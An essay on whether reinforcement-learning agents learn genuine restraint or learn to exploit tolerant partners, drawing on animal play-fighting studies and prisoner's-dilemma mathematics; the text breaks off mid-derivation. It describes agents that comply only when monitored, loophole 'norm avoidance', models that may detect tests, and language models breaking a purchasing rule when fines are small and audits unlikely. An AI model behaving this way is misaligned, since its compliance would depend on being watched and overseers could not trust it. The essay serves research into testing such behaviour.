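# Whether AI agents trained in low-stakes contact learn restraint or learn to exploit tolerant partners

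## What restraint in contact means and how to test for it

Engineers train many artificial agents by having them interact in simulation. The agents race cars, wrestle, share roads or bargain, and a learning algorithm adjusts each one according to how well it did. In most of these encounters, an agent can shove, block or cheat another without harming anyone. Research on play fighting in young animals suggested that such contact might teach restraint. Such contact might equally teach an agent to do whatever a partner or referee tolerates, and for artificial agents the question is open.

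Two racing agents could each finish a hundred simulated races without ramming anyone, but for different reasons. One avoids collisions because its designers subtract points for them, as the designers of Sony's racing agent Gran Turismo Sophy did, and a collision loses more points than it gains. The other rules out ramming without considering what it might gain. Because their race results look the same, telling the agents apart requires changing something about the race. What to change depends on what "restraint", "fair" and "norm" can mean for an agent that learns from points.

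### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the usual method. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely next time. The result is a policy, a mapping from what the agent observes to the probability of each action. Training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted a little:

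R = Σ γᵗ rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number just below 1. A penalty term is a negative number that designers add to rₜ for some event, such as a collision. The reward affects the policy only during training. A finished policy normally receives observations but no rewards, which is important for testing.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent is always roughly as strong as it is. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to wrestle and block. When each agent trained against the newest version of its opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Drawing opponents at random from older versions worked better. League training widens the pool to a varied population that includes earlier versions and agents trained by other methods.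 An agent can learn how to treat only the kinds of partner it meets, so a narrow pool is poorly suited to teaching restraint.

Games also differ in whether the players' interests overlap. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the game gives neither side a reason to spare the other. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly overlap. Two racing drivers, for example, may compete for the same corner, but both want to finish the race. The sumo bouts that Bansal and colleagues designed are nearly zero-sum. The winner gets +1000 and the loser gets −1000, but both get −1000 for a draw.

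### Force, fairness and tolerance

Low-stakes contact is interaction in which agents can hurt, block or take from one another with only small real consequences. A simulated wrestler that falls out of the ring, for example, starts the next bout undamaged. The stakes inside the reward can still be as high as the designers like, and a loss of 1000 points may be as bad as any outcome possible for the learning algorithm. The comparison to animal play therefore needs care, because a bout that is trivial for the people running it can be all-or-nothing for the learner.

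Bounded force means using less force than one could, within a limit that partners or referees accept. A weak agent that pushes as hard as it can isn't showing restraint, even if it stays within that limit. To measure restraint, a tester needs to know how much force the same body can use when nothing discourages it.

Fairness can mean at least three things here: equal outcomes, turn-taking, or keeping to agreed rules. An agent can be fair in one sense and not in another. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents compete for a single prize over many rounds. An agent that reached the prize alone took all of it, several arriving together each got a small fixed share, and if everyone arrived at once nobody got anything. The agents used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. They often scored above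 0.9 out of 1 on equality of rewards, yet they did worse than agents that moved at random on all six measures of turn-taking. Equal totals can therefore come about by chance. An agent can also keep to the rules without taking turns, like a driver who wins every race without touching anybody.

Counting broken rules can also miss exploitation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent formally keeps a norm but uses loopholes to defeat its purpose. For example, a racer might brake hard in front of a rival so that the rival hits it and is penalized for the collision, while the braking car has no violation on its record.

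Tolerance is how much harmful conduct a partner accepts before it retaliates, leaves or calls for a penalty. Exploitation is raising one's own return at a partner's expense because the partner does not respond. Testing for exploitation therefore requires comparing how an agent treats partners that respond with how it treats partners that don't. An agent that shoves every partner equally hard is only being rough, but one that shoves passive partners and leaves retaliating ones alone is exploiting tolerance.

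### Three explanations of a clean race

The dullest explanation is that the agent responds to a penalty. Suppose a win is worth W points and a loss nothing, ramming raises the chance of winning by Δp, the penalty is c, and the referee registers a ram with probability q. Ramming then pays whenever

Δp × W > q × c

With W = 100 and c = 20, ramming under a referee who sees everything is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. If the referee sees half of the rams, the threshold falls to 10 points, and if the referee is absent, any gain is enough. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) calls a rule that an agent weighs against its gains in this way a price, and compares it to a speed camera, where drivers slow down before the camera and speed up after it. Such a rule doesn't restrain the agent when the gain is large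 enough, even if detection is certain, or when nobody would notice a violation.

The agent may instead be following a convention, a pattern that each agent follows because its present partners follow it, such as driving on the right. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) ties conventions to "the weight of precedent", so an agent's behaviour changes if the precedents it has seen change. Two racers may stay apart only because, over a million laps, one has always taken the inside line and the other has always left it free. But according to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), conventions by definition cannot inhibit behaviour that individuals otherwise favour. They can make ramming pointless by keeping the cars out of each other's way, but if ramming would clearly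 benefit the agent and it still refrains, convention does not explain its restraint.

The remaining explanation is that the agent has learned a norm, a shared standard of permissible conduct backed by the reactions of others. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. Leibo and colleagues add that the pattern of sanctioning must itself be a convention among people who are mostly strangers, so a private understanding between two sparring partners would not count.

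These descriptions apply to a group and don't specify how any one member treats the norm. A whole population could punish ramming while each driver simply weighed the punishment against the gain. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes an old version of this problem from legal theory. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought of law as a set of rules for people who care only about avoiding punishment and getting benefits. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave duties a central place, and an agent that took up his "internal point of view" would be disposed to comply even without sanctions. Baum and colleagues say that a norm *excludes* the gain from a violation as a reason to act, whereas a penalty only outweighs it. Other norms can still be reasons, so a driver may hit another car to avoid killing a pedestrian but not to gain a place.

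An agent that has learned a norm in the full sense should apply it when no punishment is coming, and should apply it to others as well as to itself.

### Why clean training races cannot settle it

Suppose stewards score most races but sometimes miss a contact. One racer never rams, and another rams only at a blind corner, where the stewards can't see. In races without a blind corner, the two drive identically and earn the same rewards, so training favours neither. In a scored race that can be won only by ramming at the blind corner, the second racer wins without a penalty, and training reinforces the ramming. Unscored races give the algorithm no reward to learn from. Training therefore sometimes favours the racer who complies only when watched, and never favours the one who always complies.

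This is the central argument of Baum and colleagues, applied to a racetrack instead of office software. *Norms at a Price*, a shorter earlier version by Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), states its core formally: if two policies behave identically on every scored episode, any training objective computed from those episodes gives them the same value, and they receive the same updates. More varied training data, the standard remedy when an agent has learned the wrong goal, doesn't help here because any episode that designers add to the data is also scored.

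The argument is sound, but it only concerns what training selects for and does not predict that any given agent will cheat. The policy a run produces depends on the biases of the network and the algorithm, and *Norms at a Price* takes no position on which policy those biases favour. A bias towards simplicity would favour the driver who always complies, since that policy does not require detecting whether anyone is watching. A bias towards reusing existing skills would favour the opportunist if the network can already tell one context from another.

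The practical worry also depends on an assumption stated in the earlier paper, that the agent can predict better than chance whether an episode counts. Large language models often can tell a test from ordinary use. A small racing network may have no input that varies with the presence of a steward, and if the simulator logs every contact, there is no unmonitored part of the track to learn about. For such an agent, detection hardly matters, and the main question is whether a big enough prize outweighs the penalty. Experiments on simple agents can settle more than experiments on language models, at least on this point.

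### Five tests

Each test changes one feature of the situation and leaves the agent alone. The three explanations predict different things.

| Change | If it responds to a penalty | If it follows a convention | If it has learned a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty | Force returns | Little change while partners stay the same | Restraint continues |
| Change the partner | Restraint continues while the penalty applies | Restraint breaks down, often clumsily | Restraint continues |
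| Offer an unpunished gain by force | Takes the gain | Takes the gain if it sees one | Leaves the gain |
| Change the setting or the stakes | Force returns once the gain exceeds the penalty | Depends on whether the partners keep the pattern | Restraint continues |
| Let it sanction others | Sanctions only if that pays | Sanctions only if that pays | Sanctions violators, even as a bystander |

Real results are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Removing the penalty after training has ended changes nothing, because a finished policy receives no reward. Testers can instead resume training without the penalty and watch whether ramming returns. If it does, the penalty was probably suppressing it, but the new training might also have overridden a norm, because a reward that favours ramming will reshape any policy trained on it. If ramming doesn't return, the agent may simply have stopped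 trying it and so never discovered that it would now earn more reward.

The alternative is to tell the agent about the penalty, which is easy with language models because they can read. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, put twelve language models in charge of a company's purchasing under a rule that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine. Its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added a fine of $2,400 and said an audit was unlikely, and returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely. This is the pattern expected of an agent that treats a fine as a price. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash stayed at 100% with the small fine.

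So did Grok 4.1 Fast, but only when the rule was phrased as a command. When the prompt neutrally stated that a regulation existed, a weakly enforced fine cut its rate from 60% to 8%. The wording of a rule can therefore affect whether an agent looks rule-bound or mercenary. The experimenters prompted finished models rather than training any, so the result demonstrates the method but doesn't show what agents learn from contact. With 25 trials per condition, each figure is also uncertain by about ten points either way, which is far too little to explain a drop from 100% to 34%.

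The natural way to check for conventions is to change the partner. Researchers train several agents separately and have each one play with all the others. *ConventionPlay* (2026) records the joint return of agents i and j as entry Xᵢⱼ in a "cross-play matrix". High scores on the diagonal, where each agent plays with itself, and low scores elsewhere suggest that the agents rely on conventions that don't work with other partners.

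In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested agents in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game set in a cramped kitchen. Agents trained by a standard method scored 18.49 with their usual partners and 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. In the unfamiliar pairs, agents collided or blocked each other 28.13% of the time, about 18 percentage points more than before any training, so they had not learned a general disposition to avoid contact. By contrast, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that five separately trained sets of simulated drivers did about as well when mixed with other sets as within their own. That counts against conventions that work only among agents trained together, but it is weak evidence for a norm, since separate runs under the same reward can settle on the same habits or respond to the same penalties.

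Partner swaps can also show which agent is showing restraint. Luo and Li compare four pairings: both agents before training, both after, and the two mixed pairs. In one navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.066 after training, but the trained agent scored 0.119 lower with its untrained partner than it had before training. Making the same comparison with collisions instead of return would reveal whether an agent had learned not to hit its partner or the partner had learned to dodge. To test for exploitation, the most useful swap is between a partner that retaliates and one that tolerates everything.

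The most direct way to test whether an agent follows a norm against force or only avoids the penalty is to give it an unpunished chance to gain by force. The tester sets up a race that the agent could win by ramming, removes any response to ramming, and makes sure the agent can perceive both facts. Ramming shows that the agent had not ruled it out, but holding back is harder to interpret, because the agent may never have learned that ramming works. To check this, the tester can train a twin without the penalty and see whether it rams in the same spot. Baum and colleagues stress a further difficulty with language models, which is that a model that behaves well when it seems unobserved may have recognised the test.

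Changing the setting or the stakes tests transfer, which is whether learned behaviour persists with new partners, in new places or when more is at risk. Raising W in the inequality above is the cleanest test, because a large enough gain will sway an agent that treats contact as a penalty to be outweighed, but no gain will sway one that excludes gains from contact altogether. A finite set of trials can't prove that no gain would be large enough; it can only show that such a gain would have to be larger than those tested. Moving to a new track is a less precise test, since an agent may drive badly there for reasons unrelated to restraint. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum and colleagues suggest a way to interpret such failures. A confused agent hits walls as well as cars and suffers for it, while an agent whose compliance is conditional fails in ways that help it do the task. If the new collisions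 cluster where a shove gains a place, confusion is the less likely explanation. Raising the point values in a simulation doesn't raise the real consequences of a mistake, so success at higher values is little evidence of how an agent would behave in a car with a person in it.

The last thing to test is how the agent treats others. A sanction is a visible act of disapproval or punishment by another agent. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) treats sanctions as public events that typically punish the recipient and that any agent can learn from. For Leibo and colleagues, the audience matters as much as the target, because bystanders who see a sanction learn what the group disapproves of. If a racer gave up time to report a collision between two other cars, neither its own collision penalty nor a habit of taking the inside line would explain the report.

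An agent that sanctions others might still be acting strategically. Reporting a rival can remove it from competition, and some designers reward agents for sanctioning. Sanctions are more informative when the agent loses something by imposing them and gains nothing in return. A failure to sanction is less informative. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) inferred norms from the behaviour around them and followed them without any sanctions, because their designers had built in the willingness to comply. Many simulated racers and wrestlers have no action that would count as a protest, so testing them this way would require adding one.

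## Play fighting in animals, where the idea comes from

Young rats, dogs and many other mammals spend a good part of their time fighting without hurting one another. They chase, wrestle and pin each other, and the animal on top often gives up its advantage. The biologist Marc Bekoff proposed that these habits teach young animals to behave fairly as adults. *Toward a Theory of the Evolution of Fair Play* (Schank, Burghardt and Pellis, 2018) traces the broader idea, that play prepares the young for adult social life, to the nineteenth century. Bekoff's version rests on self-handicapping, in which an animal holds back, for example by not biting as hard as it can, and role reversal, in which the partners swap dominant and submissive positions. He also suggested that in humans this kind of play may be a basis for morality.

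The hypothesis holds only if young animals restrain themselves in play, learn something from doing so, and apply what they learn as adults when food or rank is at stake. Researchers have studied restraint in play far more closely than its effect on adult fairness.

### Holding back in rats and dogs

A playing rat tries to nuzzle its partner's nape. In a serious fight, rats bite the rump instead. Pellis and Pellis (2013), in *Rough and Tumble Play*, explain that the nuzzling resembles courtship, so it isn't a weaker version of a dangerous bite. The rat shows restraint in how firmly it holds its advantage over its partner.

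In a common position in rat play fighting, the defender rolls onto its back to protect its nape, and the attacker stands over it. If the attacker keeps its hind feet on the ground, it can hold its partner down with its forepaws, and only about 30% of the partner's counterattacks lead to a role reversal. Juvenile rats often climb onto the squirming partner with all four feet instead. They lose their balance easily in this stance, and the figure rises to 70%. This fits the definition of bounded force because the rat could have used the steadier stance.

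In dogs and wolves, self-handicapping includes dropping to the ground without being pushed, lying belly-up and licking a partner's muzzle. *Play Behavior in Wolves* (Essler, Cafazzo and colleagues, 2016) defines role reversal as an animal that is dominant outside play doing something in play that it would not normally do in a conflict. Rat researchers use the term to mean only that the attacker becomes the defender, so reversal counts from the two literatures aren't directly comparable.

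The postures of dogs and wolves are also harder to interpret. A wolf lies on its back to submit as well as to play, and a puppy that rolls over beneath a much stronger adult may have no advantage to give up. In one dog study that Essler and colleagues review, a medium-sized female played with a series of partners. The dogs mostly rolled over to avoid an attack or to launch one, and the smaller dogs didn't do it more often.

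According to Schank and colleagues, role reversals occur in only about 30% of play fights, even between well-matched juveniles. That rate alone is weak evidence about restraint, because two animals can take turns either because each lets the other recover or because neither can keep the advantage for long. Young Visayan warty pigs, for example, press their advantage when they get one, yet the losing pig still manages a counterattack about 30% of the time.

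### The 50:50 rule

If play depends on fairness, the simplest prediction is that each partner should win about half the time. Researchers call this the 50:50 rule. Essler and colleagues tested it in wolves by counting two kinds of behaviour for each pair. Offensive behaviours, such as chasing, biting or forcing the partner down, counted as winning, and self-handicapping counted as losing. For animals A and B, they calculated

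Winning index = (wins for A − wins for B) / (wins for A + wins for B)

where A's wins are its own offensive behaviours plus B's self-handicapping, and B's wins are the reverse. An index of 0 means perfect equality, 0.2 means a 60:40 split, and 1 or −1 means that one animal had the upper hand throughout.

The researchers filmed two groups of six hand-raised wolf puppies, first among themselves and then after they had joined packs of adults. When an adult played with a puppy, the adult made more offensive moves and handicapped itself less than the puppy did. The average index was 0.567 in the adult's favour, which means the adult was in the winning position about 78% of the time. Puppies of the same age played much more equally with each other, and the higher-ranking puppy neither attacked more nor handicapped itself less than its partner. Essler and colleagues suggest that the puppies may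 not yet have settled their ranks.

Essler and colleagues concluded that wolves don't follow the 50:50 rule at any age they studied. Yet the average index in the puppy packs was 0.007, almost exactly zero, because pairs that leaned towards the dominant puppy cancelled out pairs that leaned the other way. The test statistic reported for these 30 pairs, z = 4.78, is about the largest that the test can produce, and it takes that value only if every pair falls on the same side of equality. They therefore probably tested the size of each imbalance and ignored its direction, in which case any pair that wasn't exactly even counted against the rule.

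Kottferová, Skurková and colleagues (2020), in *Friendship or Competition?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about even play in German Shepherds. They filmed two litters, 14 puppies in all, at a Slovak police breeding centre and scored 2,542 interactions in 43 pairs at 7 and 9 weeks of age. Their index of evenness counted only offensive behaviours. At 7 weeks, 7% of pairs were exactly even and 58% fell between 50:50 and 60:40. At 9 weeks, the figures were 12% and 49%. Heavier puppies did not win more.

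Kottferová and colleagues report that play was symmetrical in both litters at 7 weeks, but only in the first litter at 9 weeks. Their test had the opposite weakness to the wolf test, because it kept the direction of each imbalance, so imbalances in opposite directions could cancel out. The first litter's play counted as symmetrical at 7 weeks even though one puppy won every scored interaction in three of the 28 pairs. That litter had only about 12 interactions per pair, so chance alone could have produced some lopsided scores. Much of the change in the second litter came from one male, who was nearly even with his littermates at 7 weeks but clearly losing to all five at 9 weeks.

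The share of pairs near equality is therefore more informative than either verdict. About half of the German Shepherd pairs were close to even. Adult dogs are much less so. Kottferová and colleagues cite a study by Bauer and Smuts in which 5.4% of 55 pairs were exactly even and 21.8% were completely one-sided. They also cite work by Ward and colleagues on 39 pairs of puppies from the same litters, whose play became less equal as they grew. If early play taught dogs to share the upper hand, we would expect play to become more equal with age, or at least no less equal. The growing inequality is some evidence against Bekoff's view, but it doesn't refute it, since adult play isn't the same as adult fairness over food.

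None of these counts measures force. In the wolf study, an inhibited bite counted as a win for the biter, just as a bite with a shake of the head did. If a wolf won every exchange with gentle bites, its play would score as completely unequal, even though it was holding back.

### What happens to overbearing players

An animal that always wins may lose its play partners. Bekoff observed that coyote puppies were less likely to play with others who didn't play evenly, and Schank and colleagues cite reports that overbearing players lose partners among rhesus monkeys and among eight- and nine-year-old boys. Pellis and Pellis point out that a single hard bite doesn't necessarily have this effect. The partner has to judge whether the bite was a mistake or a breach of the rules, and animals refuse to play with those who offend persistently.

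Essler and colleagues looked for this pattern in their wolves and did not find it. Unequal pairs played for as long as equal ones, both in the puppy packs and in the packs with adults. But their method could have missed the most extreme cases. They left out pairs with less than a minute of play in total and didn't count invitations that the other wolf ignored, so a wolf that the others shunned completely would hardly appear in the data.

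Rats provide more direct evidence of partner choice. Ham and Pellis (2025), in *Groups of familiar male rats form unstable partner preferences when play fighting*, watched eight groups of six juvenile males that lived together and recorded which companions each rat chose to attack playfully. Roles reversed in 47% of play fights with strongly preferred partners and in 2% of those with mostly avoided partners. Differences in weight and dominance did not predict the choice. Proximity alone did not explain it either, since rats sometimes left a nearby companion and crossed the cage to attack a preferred partner.

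These preferences changed from day to day, although a few rats stayed popular throughout. A rat that played too roughly one day may therefore have been less popular only briefly. Ham and Pellis only observed the rats, so their results don't show whether turn-taking made a partner attractive or whether rats that were already keen to play together took more turns. An experiment that made one rat more overbearing and then counted how often other rats invited it to play would separate these possibilities.

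If overbearing players do lose partners, restraint in play has a simple selfish explanation. Rats find play rewarding and seek it out, so a rat that wins too often risks losing something it wants. A rat that holds back would then be responding to a penalty that comes from its partners rather than from a designer. Observing how rats play with a partner that cannot or does not respond to overbearing play would help test this explanation.

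### Young rats with adults and with unresponsive partners

Pellis, Williams and Pellis (2017), in *Adult-Juvenile Play Fighting in Rats*, compared young rats living with a partner their own age to young rats living with an adult. There were six pairs of each kind, all female, and the adults weighed more than twice as much as their young partners. Each rat spent a day alone, then ten minutes with its partner in a dark box. The researchers repeated the test two days later.

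Pairs of juveniles made about 93 playful attacks in ten minutes and mixed pairs made about 86, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the mixed pairs, though, the juvenile made almost all of the attacks.

| Measure | Two juveniles | Juvenile and adult |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by the juvenile, per 10 minutes | 51 | 80 |
| Attacks by its partner, per 10 minutes | 40 | 6 |
| Share of the partner's defences that turned to face the attacker | 63% | 35% |
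| Pins, per 10 minutes | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Play fights with a role reversal | 30% | 13.3% |

The adults mostly dodged. When they turned to face the juvenile, they usually kicked it away with a hind foot, which prevented the prolonged wrestling that juveniles have with each other. An adult that pinned a juvenile held it down briefly and then walked off. The few role reversals happened after a juvenile had pestered an adult for long enough that the adult pushed it over and held it until it stopped struggling. When an adult attacked first, the juvenile never reversed the roles in the play fights that the researchers scored.

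The adult rats avoided play fights or used their weight to end them. They did not let the juveniles win sometimes, as some older or larger animals of other species do when they handicap themselves to keep a game going. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a young rat learns from a partner that lets it win.

Pellis and colleagues review two other kinds of experiment that come closer to testing an unresponsive partner. In one, researchers gave otherwise isolated young rats a daily session with a partner drugged so that it could move about but not play. The young rats attacked it freely, and it neither defended itself nor attacked back. These rats developed the same kind of cognitive deficits that isolation produces, whereas daily sessions with an undrugged partner prevented those deficits. In the other, Schneider and colleagues raised Wistar rats, a playful strain, with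 Fischer 344 rats, which play little. The Wistar rats launched many attacks, but their partners rarely attacked them and seldom wrestled back. As adults, the Wistar rats had poorer social skills and an altered sensitivity to pain.

Attacking a passive partner, then, does not seem to teach a young rat what play with an equal does. Pellis and colleagues argue that the give and take is the important part. A rat that has won most of the recent exchanges needs to keep track of that, hold back when it could win again, and stay calm when its partner gets on top. They propose that this exercises the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in attention, impulse control and decisions. The partner affects what a rat can learn even when the number of attacks is the same, much as the choice of opponents affected how Gran Turismo Sophy learned to drive among other cars.

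The evidence for the brain part of this account is incomplete. Earlier studies found that young rats raised with an adult prune fewer branches from nerve cells in the prefrontal cortex than rats raised with peers. But when Pellis and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown that these rats also have worse social skills, although researchers had found both effects together in hamsters.

The rat experiments also don't settle whether rats learn to exploit passive partners. As Pellis and colleagues describe them, the studies of drugged and low-playing partners measured thinking and social skills later in life, not whether a rat that had grown up with a passive partner treated other passive partners more roughly. The juveniles living with adults attacked more often than those living with peers, but this isn't clear evidence of exploitation. A playful attack is also an invitation to play, and a juvenile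 whose partner keeps dodging may have to initiate play more often.

### Growing up without play

The nearest evidence that play affects restraint in adulthood comes from experiments that prevent young animals from playing. Older experiments isolated young rats, which deprives them of all company and is stressful in itself. Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues instead divided the cage with a clear plastic barrier full of small holes (*Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, 2023). Two young rats could see, hear, smell and touch each other through it, but they couldn't wrestle. The barrier stayed in place from day 26 to day 40 of life in one version, and from day 21 to day 45 in another. The rats then lived together normally.

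Months later, the researchers put a smaller, unfamiliar male into the cage of each adult male and counted threats, pins and attacks. Males that had grown up behind the barrier were more aggressive than the others but did not differ in anxiety or in memory for objects, so the barrier had not impaired them in general. This supports the idea that play helps rats limit their aggression later, including towards strangers.

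This result falls short of Bekoff's claim, because a male that attacks an intruder less is not necessarily treating anyone fairly. The barrier also removed every part of play at once, so the result can't show whether the effect came from missing self-handicapping, role reversal or just rough contact.

In a second test from the same study, the researchers shut one rat in a small box, dripped cold water on it, and timed how long its cagemate took to push a lever and let it out. Rats of both sexes that were living behind a barrier did worse than normally housed rats. Marquardt and colleagues attribute the result to a difference in motivation, in the ability to learn the task, or in both, but only a difference in motivation would bear on fairness.

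All of this work used laboratory rats. Pellis and Pellis caution that a century of breeding for tameness may have changed what play does for them, although wild rats play too.

### When learning fairness would pay

Play exposes juveniles to predators, injury and disease, and some die while playing. Even if play can teach fairness, evolution would favour it only if fair adults had enough extra offspring to make up for those deaths. Several groups have built mathematical models or simulations to find out when this could happen.

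In 2003, Dugatkin and Bekoff modelled animals that could be fair or unfair as juveniles and again as adults. Fairness at both ages could persist, but Schank and colleagues point out that this result depends on the assumption that two consistently fair animals have the best chance of obtaining food together. Without that extra gain, an equal split could not have evolved in the model.

Durand and Schank (2015), in *The evolution of social play by learning to cooperate*, also relied on a joint gain. Their simulated adults played a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only smaller prey alone. A few cooperators in a large population do badly because most of their partners don't cooperate. Juveniles with a gene for play learned to cooperate by playing with other carriers of the gene. The gene could spread when the agents gathered in small groups.

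Cooperation of this kind doesn't have to be fair. Schank and colleagues give the example of two hunters who put equal effort into killing an elk, and then one takes 75% of the meat. The other should still join the next hunt if a quarter of an elk is more than it could catch alone. The stag-hunt model can explain why learning to work together would be beneficial, but not why the hunters would share equally.

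In their 2018 simulation, Schank and colleagues removed the joint gain to see whether equal sharing could be an advantage by itself. Each agent has one gene, which determines whether it plays as a juvenile. Childhood lasts 50 time steps. On each step, a juvenile with the play gene asks others in its group until it finds a willing partner, and the two can have one bout of play. An agent that completes five bouts becomes a fair adult. The researchers varied the risk of death per bout from zero to 0.003. At the highest setting, about 10% of the juveniles died from playing.

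Adults look for food. On each step, an adult finds an amount R with probability p and otherwise finds nothing. Selfish adults keep what they find, while fair adults put their food into a common pool and divide it equally among the fair members of their group. Pooling produces no extra food. With R = 40 and p = 0.0875, both kinds of adult receive an average of pR = 3.5 units per step. What differs is how much the income varies. For a selfish agent, the variance is

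(1 − p) p R² = 0.9125 × 0.0875 × 40² = 127.75

Fair agents in the same group all receive the same share on a given step, so the variance among them is zero. That share still varies over time, but much less than a selfish agent's income. With 20 agents in the pool, the share's variance from step to step would be about 127.75 / 20, or 6.4.

A steadier income matters because of how the agents reproduce. An adult needs 100 units to have an offspring. In the main set of runs, it gives half of its store to the offspring, keeps about 50 units, and then has to wait a fixed number of steps before it can reproduce again, as an animal does during pregnancy. With a delay of 15 steps, it gains 15 × 3.5 = 52.5 units on average during the wait, which is just enough for the next offspring when added to the 50 it kept.

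A fair agent usually has about the amount it needs when the wait between births ends. A selfish agent typically needs two finds of 40 units, and it has only about a 38% chance of making at least two in 15 steps. With fewer than two, its next birth comes late, but even four finds don't let it reproduce before the wait ends. Bad luck therefore hurts a selfish agent more than good luck helps it, and sharing reduces the effect of luck on each agent.

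For comparison, Schank and colleagues ran the same simulation with play that taught nothing. The play gene then drifted to a frequency of about 50% if play was safe, and lower if it was dangerous. When play did teach fairness, the gene reached 76% in the case above, even though play killed about 10% of juveniles. But with a dangerous form of play, the gene's frequency fell quickly as the delay moved away from 15 steps. The gene was also slightly less common with finds of 50 units than with finds of 40, although the larger finds made selfish income more variable. With small, frequent finds of 10 units, its average frequency across the different delays was barely above chance.

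The simulation shows when learning fairness through play would be beneficial, but it cannot show that animals learn it this way, because Schank and colleagues wrote the rules so that five bouts of play make an agent fair. The bouts contain no biting, self-handicapping or role reversal, and any other childhood activity with the same risk and the same assumed effect would have given identical results. The agents don't learn to limit force, and they are fair only in how they divide food.

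The rules also protect fair agents from exploitation, because only those who contribute to the pool receive a share. Schank and colleagues acknowledge that they left out adults that pretend to be fair and take food without contributing. They suggest that play might also teach animals to deal with such cheats, by showing them whom to avoid or letting them practice punishing unfair play.

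## Repeated games: when a learner profits from a tolerant partner

In Schank and colleagues' simulation, a rule in the program kept cheats away from the shared food. A wrestler or a driver usually has no such rule and has to deter a rough partner by responding to the roughness. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each of many rounds to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points in any single round, whatever the partner does, yet both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

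For agents in physical contact, cooperating means holding back and defecting means shoving. The game has no degrees of force, so it can't represent a gentle shove, but it lets us calculate how tolerant a partner can be before a learner gains by exploiting it.

### How much forgiveness makes defection pay

Suppose the partner always cooperates after the learner has cooperated. After the learner defects, the partner still cooperates with probability g and otherwise defects, so g measures the partner's tolerance. At g = 0 the partner plays tit-for-tat, copying the learner's last move, and at g = 1 it never retaliates. Some forgiveness is useful when players make mistakes, because one mistake can set off a long run of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes generous versions of tit-for-tat as more stable than the strict one for this reason.

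Now let a learner that normally cooperates defect once and then go back to cooperating. It gains 5 − 3 = 2 points in the round when it defects. In the next round the partner retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the learner then gets 0 instead of 3. After that the partner cooperates again, since it considers only the last move. Ignoring discounting, the defection pays when

2 > 3(1 − g), or g > 1/3

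If the partner forgives a defection with probability g, a learner that defects in every round gets 5 points when the partner forgives and 1 point otherwise. Its average is 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g points per round, which is more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation when g > 1/2.

Between these two thresholds, the learner does best by alternating between defection and cooperation. Defecting against a cooperating partner earns it 5 points. Cooperating in the next round earns it 3g on average and restores the partner's cooperation.

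| Learner's pattern | Average per round | g = 0 | g = 0.4 | g = 0.55 | g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Alternate | (5 + 3g)/2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.33 | 3.7 |
| Always defect | 1 + 4g | 1 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Alternating between cooperation and defection earns more than constant defection until g, the probability that the partner forgives a defection, reaches 3/5. If the partner forgives 40% of defections, a learner can earn more than it would by always cooperating if it defects every other round, but not if it defects every round.

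The lower threshold matters more in training because an agent that mostly cooperates defects only occasionally, at random, so it will make isolated defections long before it makes a hundred in a row. If g is above 1/3, these isolated defections raise its return, and the algorithm makes them more frequent.

The value of 1/3 depends on the payoffs. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) use a version in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives its partner b. Both thresholds are then g = 1 − c/b. If a player gains little by defecting and would lose a lot from retaliation, its partner can safely forgive most defections. Hilbe and colleagues note that the strategy that forgives at exactly this rate does well in evolving populations.

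### Extortion

A learner can also profit from a partner that does retaliate. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied strategies made up of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They found that a player can choose these numbers so that the two long-run scores always satisfy

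(own score − 1) = χ × (partner's score − 1)

whatever the partner does. The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. At χ = 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as its partner over that baseline.

In one such strategy with χ = 3, the player cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the partner defected, 7/26 after only it defected itself, and 0 after mutual defection. Suppose the partner always cooperates. If the extortioner cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, then in the long run

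x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x)

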